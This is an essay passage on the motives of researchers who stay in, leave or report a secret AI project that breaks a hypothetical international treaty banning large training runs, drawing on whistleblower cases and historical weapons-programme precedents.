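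Speaking out after leaving is also hard. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that Liguori told the BBC her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, and that colleagues feared reprisals. Google replied that staff could raise concerns safely and that its rules forbade retaliation. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori then helped force the company to reverse its policy of gagging former staff. Someone who left a secret project could go to prison for giving a similar interview, though Liguori, as an Italian citizen, would probably never have been admitted to an American one.

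### A treaty, and a rival that kept to it

Suppose two countries sign a treaty forbidding anyone to train AI models above a certain size. One secretly continues a banned project with 300 researchers, whose managers tell them the rival is surely cheating. Two years later, the treaty's inspectors report that they have accounted for the rival's chips and found no forbidden training. A hundred of the researchers read the report, but the other 200 work in separate compartments and never hear of it.

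The nearest precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme. Alibek left it after seeing similar evidence, though he had other reasons too, while Sandakchiev carried on working there.

A researcher who stayed out of fear of the rival might at first doubt the inspectors, since they could have missed something. He could argue, as Groves did in 1944, that it would be reckless to stop while any doubt remained. But the project is now a danger itself, because a rival that discovered it would probably start racing again. If the chance of discovery is one in ten each year, it is about 41 per cent over five years. Someone who fears a race should want the project closed before the rival discovers it.

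Fear of a rival would also make a researcher reluctant to report the project, since telling the inspectors might start the race he wants to prevent. He would probably go first to his managers or to a legislator with a security clearance, and to the inspectors only if neither acted. So if this fear is the main reason researchers stay, those who report the project are likely to include some of the people most worried about the rival.

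| Main motive | Who leaves | Who reports the project | Who finds a new reason to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival threat | Those who read the inspectors' report and believe it | Those who think the project itself will restart the race | Those who doubt the inspectors or fear another country |
| Technical fascination | Those whose work has become routine, whatever they have read | Very few, because exposure would end the work | Those close to a result, who may say that somebody has to understand such models |
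| Organisation and career | Those with savings, outside offers or friends who have already left | Few, unless the law protects their income and freedom | Most of the staff, often in words that managers supply |

Compartmentalization would help reveal researchers' motives here, though it usually hides them. The researchers who read the report and those who didn't have the same employer, similar pay and the same kind of problem to solve. Suppose that 20 of the 100 readers (20 per cent) leave within six months, but only 10 of the 200 others (5 per cent). Then the belief that the rival was cheating had probably been necessary to keep about 15 of the 100 readers at work. If both groups lost 5 per cent, it had been necessary for hardly anyone. The comparison would be fair only if the readers were not mostly senior people with better jobs to go to, and if they did not tell the others what they had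 read.

To separate fascination from career among those who stayed, the government could close the project and offer everyone a choice of two jobs. One would be dull work inspecting the rival's compliance, with the same pay and colleagues, and the other would be an equally hard research problem at a university, for less money and among strangers. People who had stayed for the problem should choose the university, and people who had stayed for their position or their colleagues should choose the inspections. Some of those who had feared the rival would want the inspection job even if it paid less.

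New reasons for continuing are the hardest to judge, because a convenient reason can also be correct. It would help if researchers had written down beforehand what finding would make them stop, much as Bethe said in February 1950 what might make him start. Someone who had named the inspectors' report as what would make him stop, and then decided after reading it that the real danger was a third country, would deserve some suspicion, though he might be right. If he had really begun to fear that country, he would want to know how far its work had got, and he would ask for a different kind of project if the present one did nothing to counter the threat.
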